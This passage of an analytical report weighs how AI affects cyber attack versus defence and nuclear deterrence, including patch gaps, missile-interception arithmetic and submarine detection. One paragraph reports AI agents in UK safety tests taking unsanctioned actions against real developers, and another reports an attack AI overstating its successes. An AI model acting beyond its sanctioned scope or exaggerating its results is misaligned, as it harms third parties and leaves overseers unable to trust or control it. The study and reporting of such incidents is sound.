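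Attempts are also cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one run on the company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Twenty hours of a human expert's time would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour. None of the three models completed the whole attack, so their figures are prices for attempts only. According to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, models get further as testers spend more on computing, with no sign of a plateau.

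GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and strip of their safeguards. AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If it stays at four to seven months, attackers could have an equivalent of Mythos Preview without safeguards between August and November 2026. However, AISI warns that its results do not show whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump of April 2026. In July, AISI and its American counterpart judged that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, trailed the leading American models.

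Criminals and governments have used AI in real attacks. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a single criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000. A month later, it detected a Chinese state campaign in which it estimated that its AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The AI's output overstated its successes and included passwords that did not work, so the human operators had to check it. Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers misused. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines leave no record with an AI company, so nobody knows how common AI-assisted attacks are.

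AI agents have also gone after real targets without being told to. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in July 2026, after similar incidents elsewhere, agents in AISI's tests took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

### The patch gap

Publishing a fix can make a flaw more dangerous for a time. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see roughly where the flaw was, and every machine without the fix is still vulnerable. The time between a fix's release and its installation on the machines that need it is called the patch gap.

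If attackers need x days after the release to build a working attack, and an owner takes y days to install the fix, the machine is exposed for

y − x days,

or not at all if the owner is faster than the attackers. The security company Mandiant calculated that for flaws first exploited in 2023, x was about five days on average, compared with 63 days in 2018 and 2019. Verizon's 2024 survey of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of their machines that had critical flaws known to be under attack. Taken together, the two figures suggest that about half of the affected machines were exposed for 50 days or more. The two companies studied different sets of flaws, so this is only a rough estimate.

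Those figures predate models like Mythos Preview, and attackers were already fast. If AI cut x from five days to one, a machine whose owner took 55 days to install the fix would be exposed for 54 days instead of 50. If AI helped the owner install it in ten days, the exposure would fall to between five and nine days, depending on x. In this calculation, defenders gain much more from faster installation than attackers do from faster attacks.

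Defenders worry more about the number of flaws. Attackers have historically exploited only a small share of published flaws, partly because each attack took skilled work. If AI does that work, attackers can exploit many more. Defenders will also have far more fixes to install, and each one may need testing first. Anthropic says a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

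The software industry delays publishing the details of flaws to protect users who are slow to install fixes. Researchers usually keep a new flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner, and Mozilla normally keeps its detailed reports private for several months after the fix. The delay helps less if an AI model can work out the flaw from the fix alone. Stenberg says that as soon as curl announces fixes, many researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes and gaps in the fixes. They report what they find, but criminals could run the same search and keep the results secret.

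Attackers can also do great harm without AI when computer owners are slow to install fixes. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later WannaCry, a malicious program that locked people's files for ransom, spread around the world through the same flaw. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England.

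### Large firms and trailing organisations

Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about the organisations on the slow side of this gap, which they call "trailing-edge organizations". These depend on old software, have few security staff and take a long time to install fixes. Murphy and Stone accept that AI may give some well-equipped companies excellent security, but argue that most organisations are nothing like those companies and will be hurt by AI in two ways.

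AI makes it profitable to attack them. A criminal has a financial reason to attack if

p × G > C,

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain and C is the cost of the attempt. Suppose a small company would pay a $10,000 ransom and an attack on it works one time in ten. The expected gain is $1,000, which does not justify $2,000 of expert labour. If an AI system makes the attempt for $85, the attack is worthwhile even if it works only one time in 100.

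AI also lets attackers exploit a new flaw sooner. A trailing organisation that spends three years learning to repair flaws as fast as today's best defenders may therefore still be too slow. Murphy and Stone conclude that these organisations need to repair flaws faster than today's leaders do, and need software that can withstand an attack for longer.

Cleaning up only part of a break-in may protect an organisation less than it used to, because what remains could give the next attacker an easier way in. RAND saw one AI model build on the progress that a different model had already made in breaking into a system.

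Lohn's survey gives a reason not to extend this pessimism to everyone. He weighed the arguments for each side's advantage, and also asked how AI would change each of 48 claims about the general character of conflict between computer networks. He found 44 separate effects, some of which help attackers, some defenders and some neither. He also expects the effects to come early, because cyberattacks and defences are already digital, so developers can train AI on them directly. The results of 2026 support both conclusions. Finding flaws has become much cheaper for both sides, but the cost of installing a fix in a water plant has hardly changed.

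Large software firms are probably gaining. They own their code, had some of the best models before most attackers did, and can pay people to deal with what the models find. Many can also send fixes to their customers automatically. Firefox is the best-documented case, though a full year of monthly figures would be more convincing than one extraordinary April. If Mozilla keeps searching and finds fewer serious flaws each month, that will be good evidence that it is running out of them. The firms could still lose this advantage if they use AI to write new code faster than they check it. Mozilla rightly plans to scan each change as its programmers add it.

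Volunteer projects such as curl are in between. Their code is getting better, but the work puts a strain on maintainers that Stenberg doubts many projects could bear for long. Large firms depend on this code too, so the backlog also affects them.

Hospitals are probably losing ground to attackers. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, joined the AI Cyber Challenge in 2024 (*Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*), and better tools for finding flaws should eventually make medical software safer. But hospitals usually cannot fix a scanner's software themselves. They have to wait for the manufacturer's fix, then take the scanner out of use to install it. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting the model, there may never be a fix.

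Small businesses vary more. Those that work in an automatically updated browser, with email and accounts run by a large provider, get many of the large firms' improvements at no extra cost, while those that depend on an old server get very few. AI can also help with some threats that don't involve flaws in code. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account. When AISI tested several ordinary models on its own research platform, every one found something worth fixing, though a business still needs someone who can act on such findings.

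Nobody has yet measured a rise in successful attacks on these organisations that AI clearly caused, so the case that they are losing rests on their greater exposure. Most of them could suffer badly without endangering civilisation, so their losses would not refute the computer claim. Many power and water companies have the same old equipment and small staffs, but an attack on them could cut off essential services to millions of people. Models are starting to complete simulated attacks on industrial systems like theirs, though so far only when nobody is defending the systems.

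## Intercepting a nuclear attack in bulk

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launched from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, 11,000 kilometres away. Its engines burn for the first few minutes, then the warhead separates and coasts through space before re-entering the atmosphere. The nuclear claim is that AI-enabled industry could build so many interceptors that few warheads would reach their targets, even if a rival launched hundreds at once. Whether that is plausible depends on how many interceptors each warhead requires, how often interceptors miss, and what each costs compared with an additional enemy missile.

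### Three chances to stop a missile

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains the engineering in detail. It considers only an attack by one to ten North Korean missiles, not the larger and more sophisticated arsenals of Russia and China. It concludes that American defences have little ability to stop even that small attack, and that this will probably remain true for 15 years.

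| Phase of flight | Duration | What helps the defender | What hinders the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost (engines burning) | 3–5 minutes | One large, bright target that still carries its warheads and decoys | Interceptors must start nearby and almost at once |
| Midcourse (coasting in space) | 20–30 minutes | Time for more than one attempt, from bases at home | Decoys travel alongside the warhead |
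| Terminal (re-entering the atmosphere) | Under a minute | Air slows the light decoys | Each base protects only a small area |

To hit a missile in its boost phase, an interceptor fired from land, a ship or an aircraft must usually start within about 500 kilometres of the point of impact. North Korea's Hwasong-18 burns solid fuel for only about 170 seconds, and an interceptor would have to hit it within 145 seconds to protect the whole continental United States. The American Physical Society found that if North Korea launched a Hwasong-18 towards Boston from the north of the country, even an interceptor flying at 5 kilometres a second could not reach it in time from any safe position outside China and Russia.

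The midcourse phase allows more time, but there is no air in space to separate heavy objects from light ones, so a balloon and a warhead released together follow the same path. The warhead is only about a metre long, and an attacker can make metal-coated balloons that look the same to radar and heat sensors. The attacker can also hide the warhead inside one balloon and release empty ones around it. These objects appear only as points of light to the interceptor's kill vehicle, the part that steers into the target, until a few seconds before impact. A defender who cannot tell which point is the warhead has to shoot at all of them.

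Air resistance strips away the light decoys in the terminal phase, but only about ten seconds before the warhead explodes. An interceptor must therefore start very close to the target, so a terminal defence can cover a city or a military base but not a country.

### The American system today

The United States relies on the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California, each costing about $70 million. In 20 tests since 1999, interceptors destroyed their targets 11 times, a success rate of 55 per cent. With so few tests, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be between 32 and 77 per cent.

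Those conditions were much easier than the conditions of a war. According to the American Physical Society, only two tests used targets with the range of an ICBM, and none used several attacking missiles at once. In every successful test, the organisers chose a time when the sun lit the target brightly against a dark sky. When the organisers included decoys, they made the decoys much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference.

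The Pentagon is more positive. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the first edition of the study. The Pentagon's testing office says the system has shown that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The physicists accept that it may have some capability against such an attack, so the dispute is mostly about whether a real enemy would keep its attack that simple.

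Because interceptors often miss, the military would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead. At four each, 44 interceptors can engage 11 objects. One missile carrying a warhead and ten convincing decoys would use up the whole stock.

Defences against shorter-range missiles have done better, but they face an easier task. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. About half failed on their own, and Israeli and American defences stopped an estimated 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. Those missiles travelled at about 3 kilometres a second, compared with more than 7 for an ICBM's warhead. The ones that got through did little harm, largely because air bases are relatively hard to damage, whereas a single nuclear warhead that reached a city would have been a catastrophe.

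### Why space interceptors must be so numerous

Interceptors in orbit can reach a missile in its boost phase wherever the enemy launches it. But a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so nearly all the interceptors are too far from the launch site at any given moment.

A rough calculation shows how many a defender needs. The American Physical Society assumes an interceptor that accelerates at ten times the force of gravity until it reaches 4 kilometres a second. It covers about 80 kilometres in the 41 seconds this takes, so after t seconds (if t is more than 41) it has travelled about

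4t − 80 kilometres.

Sensors need about 45 seconds to detect a Hwasong-18 and work out where to aim. If the interceptor must arrive within 165 seconds of the missile's launch, it has 120 seconds to fly and can reach a missile 400 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers about 0.1 per cent of the Earth's surface, so with 1,600 evenly spread interceptors, an average of 1.6 would be within range. The older Hwasong-15 burns for much longer, so the interceptor has 220 seconds to fly. This doubles its reach to 800 kilometres and quadruples the area it covers, so 400 interceptors give the same average.

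These totals match the study's own figures, which come from a more careful method that guarantees at least one interceptor within range at all times:

| Attack | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, says that reliably destroying one Hwasong-18 missile would take "more than 1,600" interceptors. The essay is right to treat 1,600 as a minimum, because that many would guarantee only one interceptor within range, which would have to hit, and would not cover Alaska and some northern cities.

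The numbers for ten missiles are based on launches from the same area at almost the same time. New interceptors move into position after about 200 seconds, and missiles launched from distant sites would meet different interceptors. A constellation that can stop ten missiles from one area could therefore stop more than ten from an arsenal spread across a continent. But a rival could try to overwhelm it by building new missiles close together and launching them all at once.

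### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence that would include interceptors in space. He later named it Golden Dome and said it would cost $175 billion and take three years. According to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*, the official estimate has since risen to $185 billion, and completion is expected by 2035.

*Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), by the Congressional Budget Office, a nonpartisan agency that advises Congress, puts the cost of the system described in Trump's order much higher, at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that over 60 per cent of that would pay for 7,800 interceptors in space. Together they could engage ten missiles at once. Each would cost $22 million and last about five years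 before the thin air at that height dragged it down, so the United States would have to buy roughly 30,000 over the 20 years.

The system would also include 180 midcourse interceptors at three sites, enough to fire four at each of 45 objects. The Congressional Budget Office warns that the system would not be "an impenetrable shield" and that Russia or China could overwhelm it with the missiles they already have.

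Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, calls the outside estimates false because they describe a system he is not building. It also reports that David Mosher, who leads the budget office's work on national security, said in August 2026 that he knew nothing about what the Pentagon was building because Guetlein's office had refused to meet his staff. The two figures are for different things, so the gap between them does not show that either is wrong. But a system costing $185 billion would probably have far fewer interceptors in space. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimates that Golden Dome could cost from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on how many space interceptors it has.

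Guetlein said that his office had already committed 90 per cent of the $22.5 billion it had received from Congress. The Space Force has made agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies to develop prototype space interceptors. In July 2026 the military tested an early version of Golden Dome. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) notes that the orbiting constellation does not yet exist, so the test could not have included it. The constellation may never be built, since Guetlein has told Congress that he will not put boost-phase interceptors into production unless they are affordable.

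### How many warheads would get through

Suppose that a rival launches 1,000 warheads and that each midcourse interceptor succeeds 55 per cent of the time, as in the American tests. If a defender fires n interceptors at each warhead and their misses are independent, the expected number that arrive is

1,000 × 0.45<sup>n</sup>.

If each warhead travels with ten decoys that the defender cannot recognise, there are 11,000 objects to shoot at instead of 1,000.

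| Shots at each object | Warheads expected to arrive | Interceptors without decoys | Interceptors with ten decoys per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 203 | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 41 | 4,000 | 44,000 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 9,000 | 99,000 |
| 15 | 0.006 | 15,000 | 165,000 |

Four shots at each warhead stop about 96 per cent of them, but the remaining 41 could still destroy dozens of cities, so mutually assured destruction would survive. With nine shots, the expected loss falls below one city, but there is still a 53 per cent chance that at least one warhead arrives. Fifteen shots reduce that chance to 0.6 per cent. If a first strike had left the rival with only 100 warheads, the defender would need a tenth as many interceptors to take the same number of shots at each one.

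Firing in two volleys would cut the number of interceptors needed from 9,000 to about 4,200, or from 99,000 to about 46,000 with decoys. The defender would fire four at every object, check which had survived, and fire five more at each of those. But the American Physical Society reports that the United States has never tested its system this way and does not appear to have sensors that could reliably confirm that a warhead had been destroyed.

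### When interceptors miss together

The table assumes that each shot has an independent 55 per cent chance of success. In practice, interceptors often miss for a shared reason. They may have the same design flaw, or all chase the same decoy because the radar has mistaken it for a warhead. Firing more of them does not correct either problem.

Suppose that the defence mistakes 5 per cent of warheads for harmless debris and so can never hit them. If the overall success rate is still 55 per cent, interceptors hit the other warheads about 58 per cent of the time. With four shots at each object, about 80 warheads now get through instead of 41. With nine shots, about 50 get through instead of 0.8, and even an unlimited supply of interceptors would hardly reduce that number.

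A design flaw shared by every interceptor could be worse. If there is a 5 per cent chance that such a flaw makes them all miss, firing nine interceptors at each of 1,000 warheads again lets through about 50 on average, but if the flaw exists, all 1,000 arrive.

The history of the American kill vehicle suggests that shared flaws are a real danger. The Missile Defense Agency made seven major attempts to fix it in 15 years, and cancelled the last in 2019. The Pentagon also put most of its interceptors into service before their design had passed an interception test.

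More testing would find many such flaws. Each test of the system costs $200 million to $300 million, which helps explain why there have been only 20 in about 25 years. By contrast, the US Navy tests its Trident missile about five times a year. If AI-enabled industry cut the price of a test to a hundredth, 300 tests would cost $600 million to $900 million. If none of them revealed a shared flaw, that would be good evidence that such flaws were rare under the conditions tested. It would be much weaker evidence that the system could handle enemy decoys the testers had never seen.

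### Cheaper interceptors

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that AI could make bulk interception affordable. He suggests that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold by the mid-2030s. His argument does not require advances in robotics, because much of the cost of aerospace equipment comes from engineers, testing, paperwork and administration. He gives the example of a star tracker, which satellites use to work out which way they are facing. It can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

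Pimpale supports this with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales took another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent went mainly on production and launches. If AI made research, administration and sales free but changed nothing else, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of today's level. For total costs to fall tenfold, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. AI could do some production work, such as quality engineering, but the companies would still need materials and people to weld and assemble the rockets.

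Mass production might provide the rest of the saving. The American Physical Society cites SpaceX's plan to build and launch 12,000 Starlink communications satellites for about $3 million per tonne. At that rate, a space interceptor weighing 600 kilograms, as the study assumes, would cost $1.8 million, about a twelfth of the Congressional Budget Office's $22 million. Starlink satellites don't carry a fast rocket or have to hit a missile, and the society adds that no Pentagon programme has achieved such commercial savings across a whole system. Still, the comparison makes a tenfold fall in cost believable. A hundredfold fall is much more speculative and would probably need the automated factories Shulman describes.

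Cheaper launches would do little to reduce the budget office's cost estimate for the space interceptors. The estimate already assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram, lower than typical prices today, and at that price launches make up less than 5 per cent of the cost. However, large rockets could put very many interceptors in orbit. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale proposes about 100,000. At 600 kilograms each, they would weigh 60,000 tonnes. Launching them would take 600 flights of a rocket that could carry 100 tonnes, the capacity Elon Musk says SpaceX's Starship will have.

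### Better aim and other weapons

AI might also help the defender to recognise decoys. If each warhead came with ten decoys and AI could rule out nine of them, the defender would have two objects to shoot at per warhead instead of 11. But the system must almost never mistake a warhead for a decoy. If it dismissed 1 per cent of 1,000 warheads, ten would arrive without anyone firing at them. AI can use only the differences that the sensors detect, and an attacker designs decoys to leave as few as possible.

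Faster calculation would help a little in the boost phase. If AI cut ten seconds from the time needed to aim at a Hwasong-18, an interceptor could fly about 40 kilometres further, and the constellation could be about a sixth smaller. Letting AI decide whether to fire would shrink the constellation far more. The study's requirement for one Hwasong-18 falls from 3,600 interceptors to 1,600 without the 30 seconds allowed for people to consider whether the launch is really an attack. A mistake could be very serious, because the interceptors would probably come down in China or Russia.

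Lasers are attractive because they do not run out of interceptors. The American Physical Society cites an earlier calculation that a well-focused three-megawatt laser could disable a solid-fuel missile up to about 300 kilometres away in five to 20 seconds. In 100 seconds, it could stop between five and 20 missiles, ignoring the time needed to change targets. Such a laser would be at least 60 times as powerful as those the US Army sent to the Middle East for trials in 2024, which ranged from 10 to 50 kilowatts. The society reports widespread agreement that laser weapons of this kind will not be feasible within 15 years. AI might shorten that period, but a laser in orbit would still spend most of its time too far from the launch sites to hit the missiles.

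Terminal interceptors around every city would avoid the problem of light decoys, but each city would need enough of them to meet a concentrated attack. Suppose a country has 100 cities and expects ten warheads at each. At nine shots per warhead, it needs 90 interceptors per city, or 9,000 in all. But the attacker might send all 1,000 warheads to ten cities, 100 at each. To prepare every city for that, the country would need 90,000 interceptors, nearly as many as it would need against ten decoys per warhead in midcourse. An AI-enabled industry might be able to build that many, but the interceptors would have only seconds to work.

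### The price of one more warhead

The most important comparison is between the cost of adding a warhead and the cost of stopping it. The American Physical Society puts the cost of an extra ICBM at about $20 million, based on the US Minuteman III. In the table below, each missile carries one warhead and the defender aims to let only about one warhead in 1,000 through. The last column assumes that AI raises the interceptors' success rate to 90 per cent, so that three shots at each warhead are enough, and lets the defender rule out nine decoys in ten. The figures in brackets are the defender's cost divided by the attacker's $20 million.

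| Price of one interceptor | No decoys (9 shots) | Ten decoys (99 shots) | Ten decoys, better AI (6 shots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million (today) | $630 million (32) | $6.9 billion (347) | $420 million (21) |
| $7 million (a tenth) | $63 million (3) | $693 million (35) | $42 million (2) |
| $700,000 (a hundredth) | $6.3 million (0.3) | $69 million (3.5) | $4.2 million (0.2) |

At today's prices, intercepting 1,000 warheads would cost $630 billion without decoys and $6.9 trillion with them. If prices fell tenfold, even the defence against decoys would cost $693 billion, which a very rich country could afford over many years, but the attacker could still add warheads for much less than the defender would pay to stop them. The defender gains the advantage if interceptors cost a hundredth of today's price and there are no good decoys, or if AI can recognise most of the decoys. Putting several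 warheads on one missile would make each warhead cheaper and shift the advantage back towards the attacker.

Pimpale's example depends on a larger fall in price than he forecasts. He supposes that a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, and says it would become rational to build more interceptors if they cost only $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold fall he expects by the mid-2030s would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Since interceptors sometimes miss, the defender would still pay more than the price of a missile for each warhead it stopped.

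Space interceptors do far worse in this comparison. The budget office's constellation would cost $743 billion over 20 years and engage ten missiles. That is about $74 billion per missile, or 3,700 times the price of adding one missile. Even if the constellation cost a hundredth as much, the ratio would still be 37. However, space interceptors destroy a missile before it releases any decoys or additional warheads. If each missile carried ten warheads, stopping each warhead would cost about $74 million after the same hundredfold fall in cost.

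At the budget office's rate of 780 interceptors per missile, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could engage about 128 missiles launched together from one area, far fewer than 1,000. His proposal is for a country that has already destroyed most of its rival's missiles on the ground and needs to stop the rest. Replacing a fifth of the interceptors every year would cost $440 billion at today's estimated price and $44 billion at a tenth of that price. The lower figure is about four times recent annual US spending on missile defence, so he is right that a superpower could afford it.

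These comparisons all assume that the enemy's missile still costs $20 million. If AI made the rival's factories just as efficient, its missiles would get cheaper too, and the ratios would return to those in the top row of the table. With today's accuracy, the defender's costs would have to fall about 32 times as far as the attacker's to break even without decoys, and about 350 times as far against ten good decoys per warhead. A defender could still win without breaking even if it could outspend its rival by more than the ratio in the table.

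## How a nuclear rival could keep its deterrent

A rival that cannot build missiles as fast as the other side builds interceptors may still keep its deterrent. It can hide more of its existing weapons, deliver them by routes the interceptors do not cover, or threaten another kind of retaliation. But the other side can use AI to find the hidden weapons and destroy them before launch. Whether defence can dominate in the nuclear case therefore depends on how well each side can hide or find weapons, as well as on the price of interceptors.

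### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, including about 4,012 that were deployed. The United States and Russia each have roughly 3,700 to 4,400 warheads in their stockpiles and over 1,700 deployed, according to SIPRI figures reported in The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*. China has 620, India 190 and Pakistan 170, according to Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026). North Korea may have about 60, with enough material for at least 30 more, DW reports.

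China's arsenal is growing fastest. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* reports that China has loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields. By about 2030 China could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States, though only about a quarter as many warheads.

Few treaty limits remain. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. New START, which capped American and Russian deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 each, expired in February 2026. It counted each bomber as one warhead, so its totals were lower than SIPRI's. China joined neither treaty. Russia's quickest response to growing missile defences may therefore be to load stored warheads onto missiles that have room for them, which requires no new factories.

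### Why a partial shield still matters

A shield that could never stop a full attack might stop the warheads left after a counterforce strike. The table shows how many warheads from three current arsenals would get through a shield that stops 90 per cent of them. It multiplies each arsenal by the share that survives the strike, then by 10 per cent. The table overstates what China and North Korea could fire at once because it counts their whole stockpiles, while for Russia it counts only deployed warheads.

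| Rival | No first strike | First strike destroys 90% | First strike destroys 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (1,700 warheads) | 170 arrive | 17 | 1.7 |
| China (620) | 62 | 6 | 0.6 |
| North Korea (60) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats defences as a way to intercept missiles that survive a first strike, and Pimpale says such a strike is viable only with missile defence.

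The attacker could fare much worse than these averages, because warheads on the same submarine survive or are destroyed together. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If one fully loaded submarine escaped, 20 warheads would get through the shield.

The same multiplication shows that the rival's cheapest remedy is to hide more of its warheads. Suppose it has 1,000 warheads, of which 100 would survive a first strike, and the shield improves so that 5 per cent of the survivors get through instead of 10 per cent. The rival could restore the original threat by building another 1,000 warheads or by hiding another 100 of those it already has.

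### Getting through or round the shield

Pimpale accepts that a rival can keep its deterrent for a time by building more warheads, because the attacker must then expand its own forces before it can again be confident of defeating them. If only the attacker has AI-enabled industry, the rival may pay more for each new silo than the attacker pays to defeat it. A small power may also run out of plutonium or enriched uranium before it runs out of money.

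Faster-burning boosters give interceptors in space less time to reach a missile. If a missile burned for 50 seconds less than North Korea's Hwasong-18, an interceptor could reach it from only 200 kilometres away, rather than 400. The defender would therefore need four times as many interceptors in orbit. AI could help the rival's engineers design such a motor, but it could not restore the time the defender had lost.

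The rival could also attack the shield's satellites. It would need to destroy only the interceptors close enough to reach its missiles, which for a given Hwasong-18 is about one in 1,000. That is one or two interceptors in a constellation of 1,600, and about 100 in Pimpale's proposed constellation of 100,000. Others would soon replace them, because satellites in low orbit cross an area 800 kilometres wide in less than two minutes. The rival would have to launch its missiles almost together, or keep destroying interceptors as they arrived. AI-enabled industry would let the defender orbit more interceptors and let the rival build more weapons to shoot them down. Interceptors might defend themselves, but any used for that could not then stop a missile.

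Cruise missiles fly low through the air, where interceptors built to work in space cannot hit them and the curve of the Earth hides them from distant radar. But they are slow, so AI-enabled industry may help the defender most against them, by supplying enough cheap air defences to cover a coastline. It is harder to stop hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at very high speed, or weapons that briefly enter orbit and can approach from any direction. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that if both kinds of weapon change course unpredictably and travel with decoys, tracking them all soon becomes impossible for any computer.

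Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself and could get round missile defences by travelling thousands of miles underwater to an enemy port. A submarine could carry it, or it might wait on the seabed. Fearon links Russia's interest in such weapons to its worries about American missile defence and the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But Poseidon threatens only places near the sea, and AI-enabled industry could fill the approaches to major ports with sensors and underwater drones. These would have much less water to search than a fleet hunting submarines across an ocean.

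A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities before a war. Fearon notes that drug smugglers regularly succeed despite great efforts to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. He says it would be remarkable if AI could detect every such attempt. AI-enabled industry might allow a defender to inspect far more cargo than people can, but the defender would have to find every device. But the state that hid a bomb abroad might lose control of it, and its discovery could start the war it was meant to prevent.

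A rival could also threaten to use weapons of mass destruction that do not have to get past missile defences. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions an engineered pathogen and a huge "salted" bomb, which a state could set off at home to spread lasting radioactivity. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, suggest that a weak state could threaten to detonate a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory, perhaps causing a nuclear winter. No interceptor could stop a state from setting off bombs at home, though a threat to poison the whole world is hard to believe except from a government facing destruction. AI could make a pathogen easier to design, but if defence can dominate against biological weapons, respirators and clean air would make pathogens a much weaker substitute for nuclear weapons.

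### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find, because radar barely penetrates seawater and sound travels through it in complicated ways. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. An AI system could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites. Pimpale expects cheap satellites to make this practical. He proposes radar satellites to detect submarines' wakes, and laser satellites that could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, because the satellites would detect it only occasionally.

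More sensors do not eliminate false alarms. Suppose the attacker divides 50 million square kilometres of ocean into 500,000 squares, each ten kilometres wide. If the system wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 1,000 empty squares, it produces about 500 false contacts in a search for perhaps ten real submarines. The attacker could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more real submarines. The rival can make the search harder by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines underwater.

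The attacker must also find every submarine at the same time. If it has a 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten, and the chances are independent, it has only a 60 per cent chance of finding them all. To have a 99 per cent chance of finding them all, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one.

In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Russia and China keep theirs in "bastions", waters near their own coasts that they protect with aircraft, ships and other submarines. Better sensors and underwater drones help them guard these waters, and are much easier to install and maintain near home than off an enemy's coast. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt them with. It had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in service in 2022.

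Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, similarly considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Of the technologies he examined, including quantum sensors and satellites, only AI for analysing passive sonar improved detection, and only gradually. This contradicts Pimpale's hopes for satellites. Climate change may also be making submarines harder to find, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied.

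Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues disagree, arguing in *Transparent Oceans?* that keeping submarines hidden may become impossible. Concealment has also failed temporarily before. For parts of the 1960s to 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the United States could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal in one strike.

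### Finding launchers on the road

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. The case that AI could help find these missiles is stronger than it is for missiles at sea. Satellites and aircraft already collect more data than analysts can examine, and a program that recognised the trucks could search that data quickly. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) concluded that new technology was giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

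An old sighting soon loses its value. If a truck can drive at v kilometres an hour and the attacker last saw it t hours ago, it could be anywhere in an area of up to

π(vt)<sup>2</sup> square kilometres.

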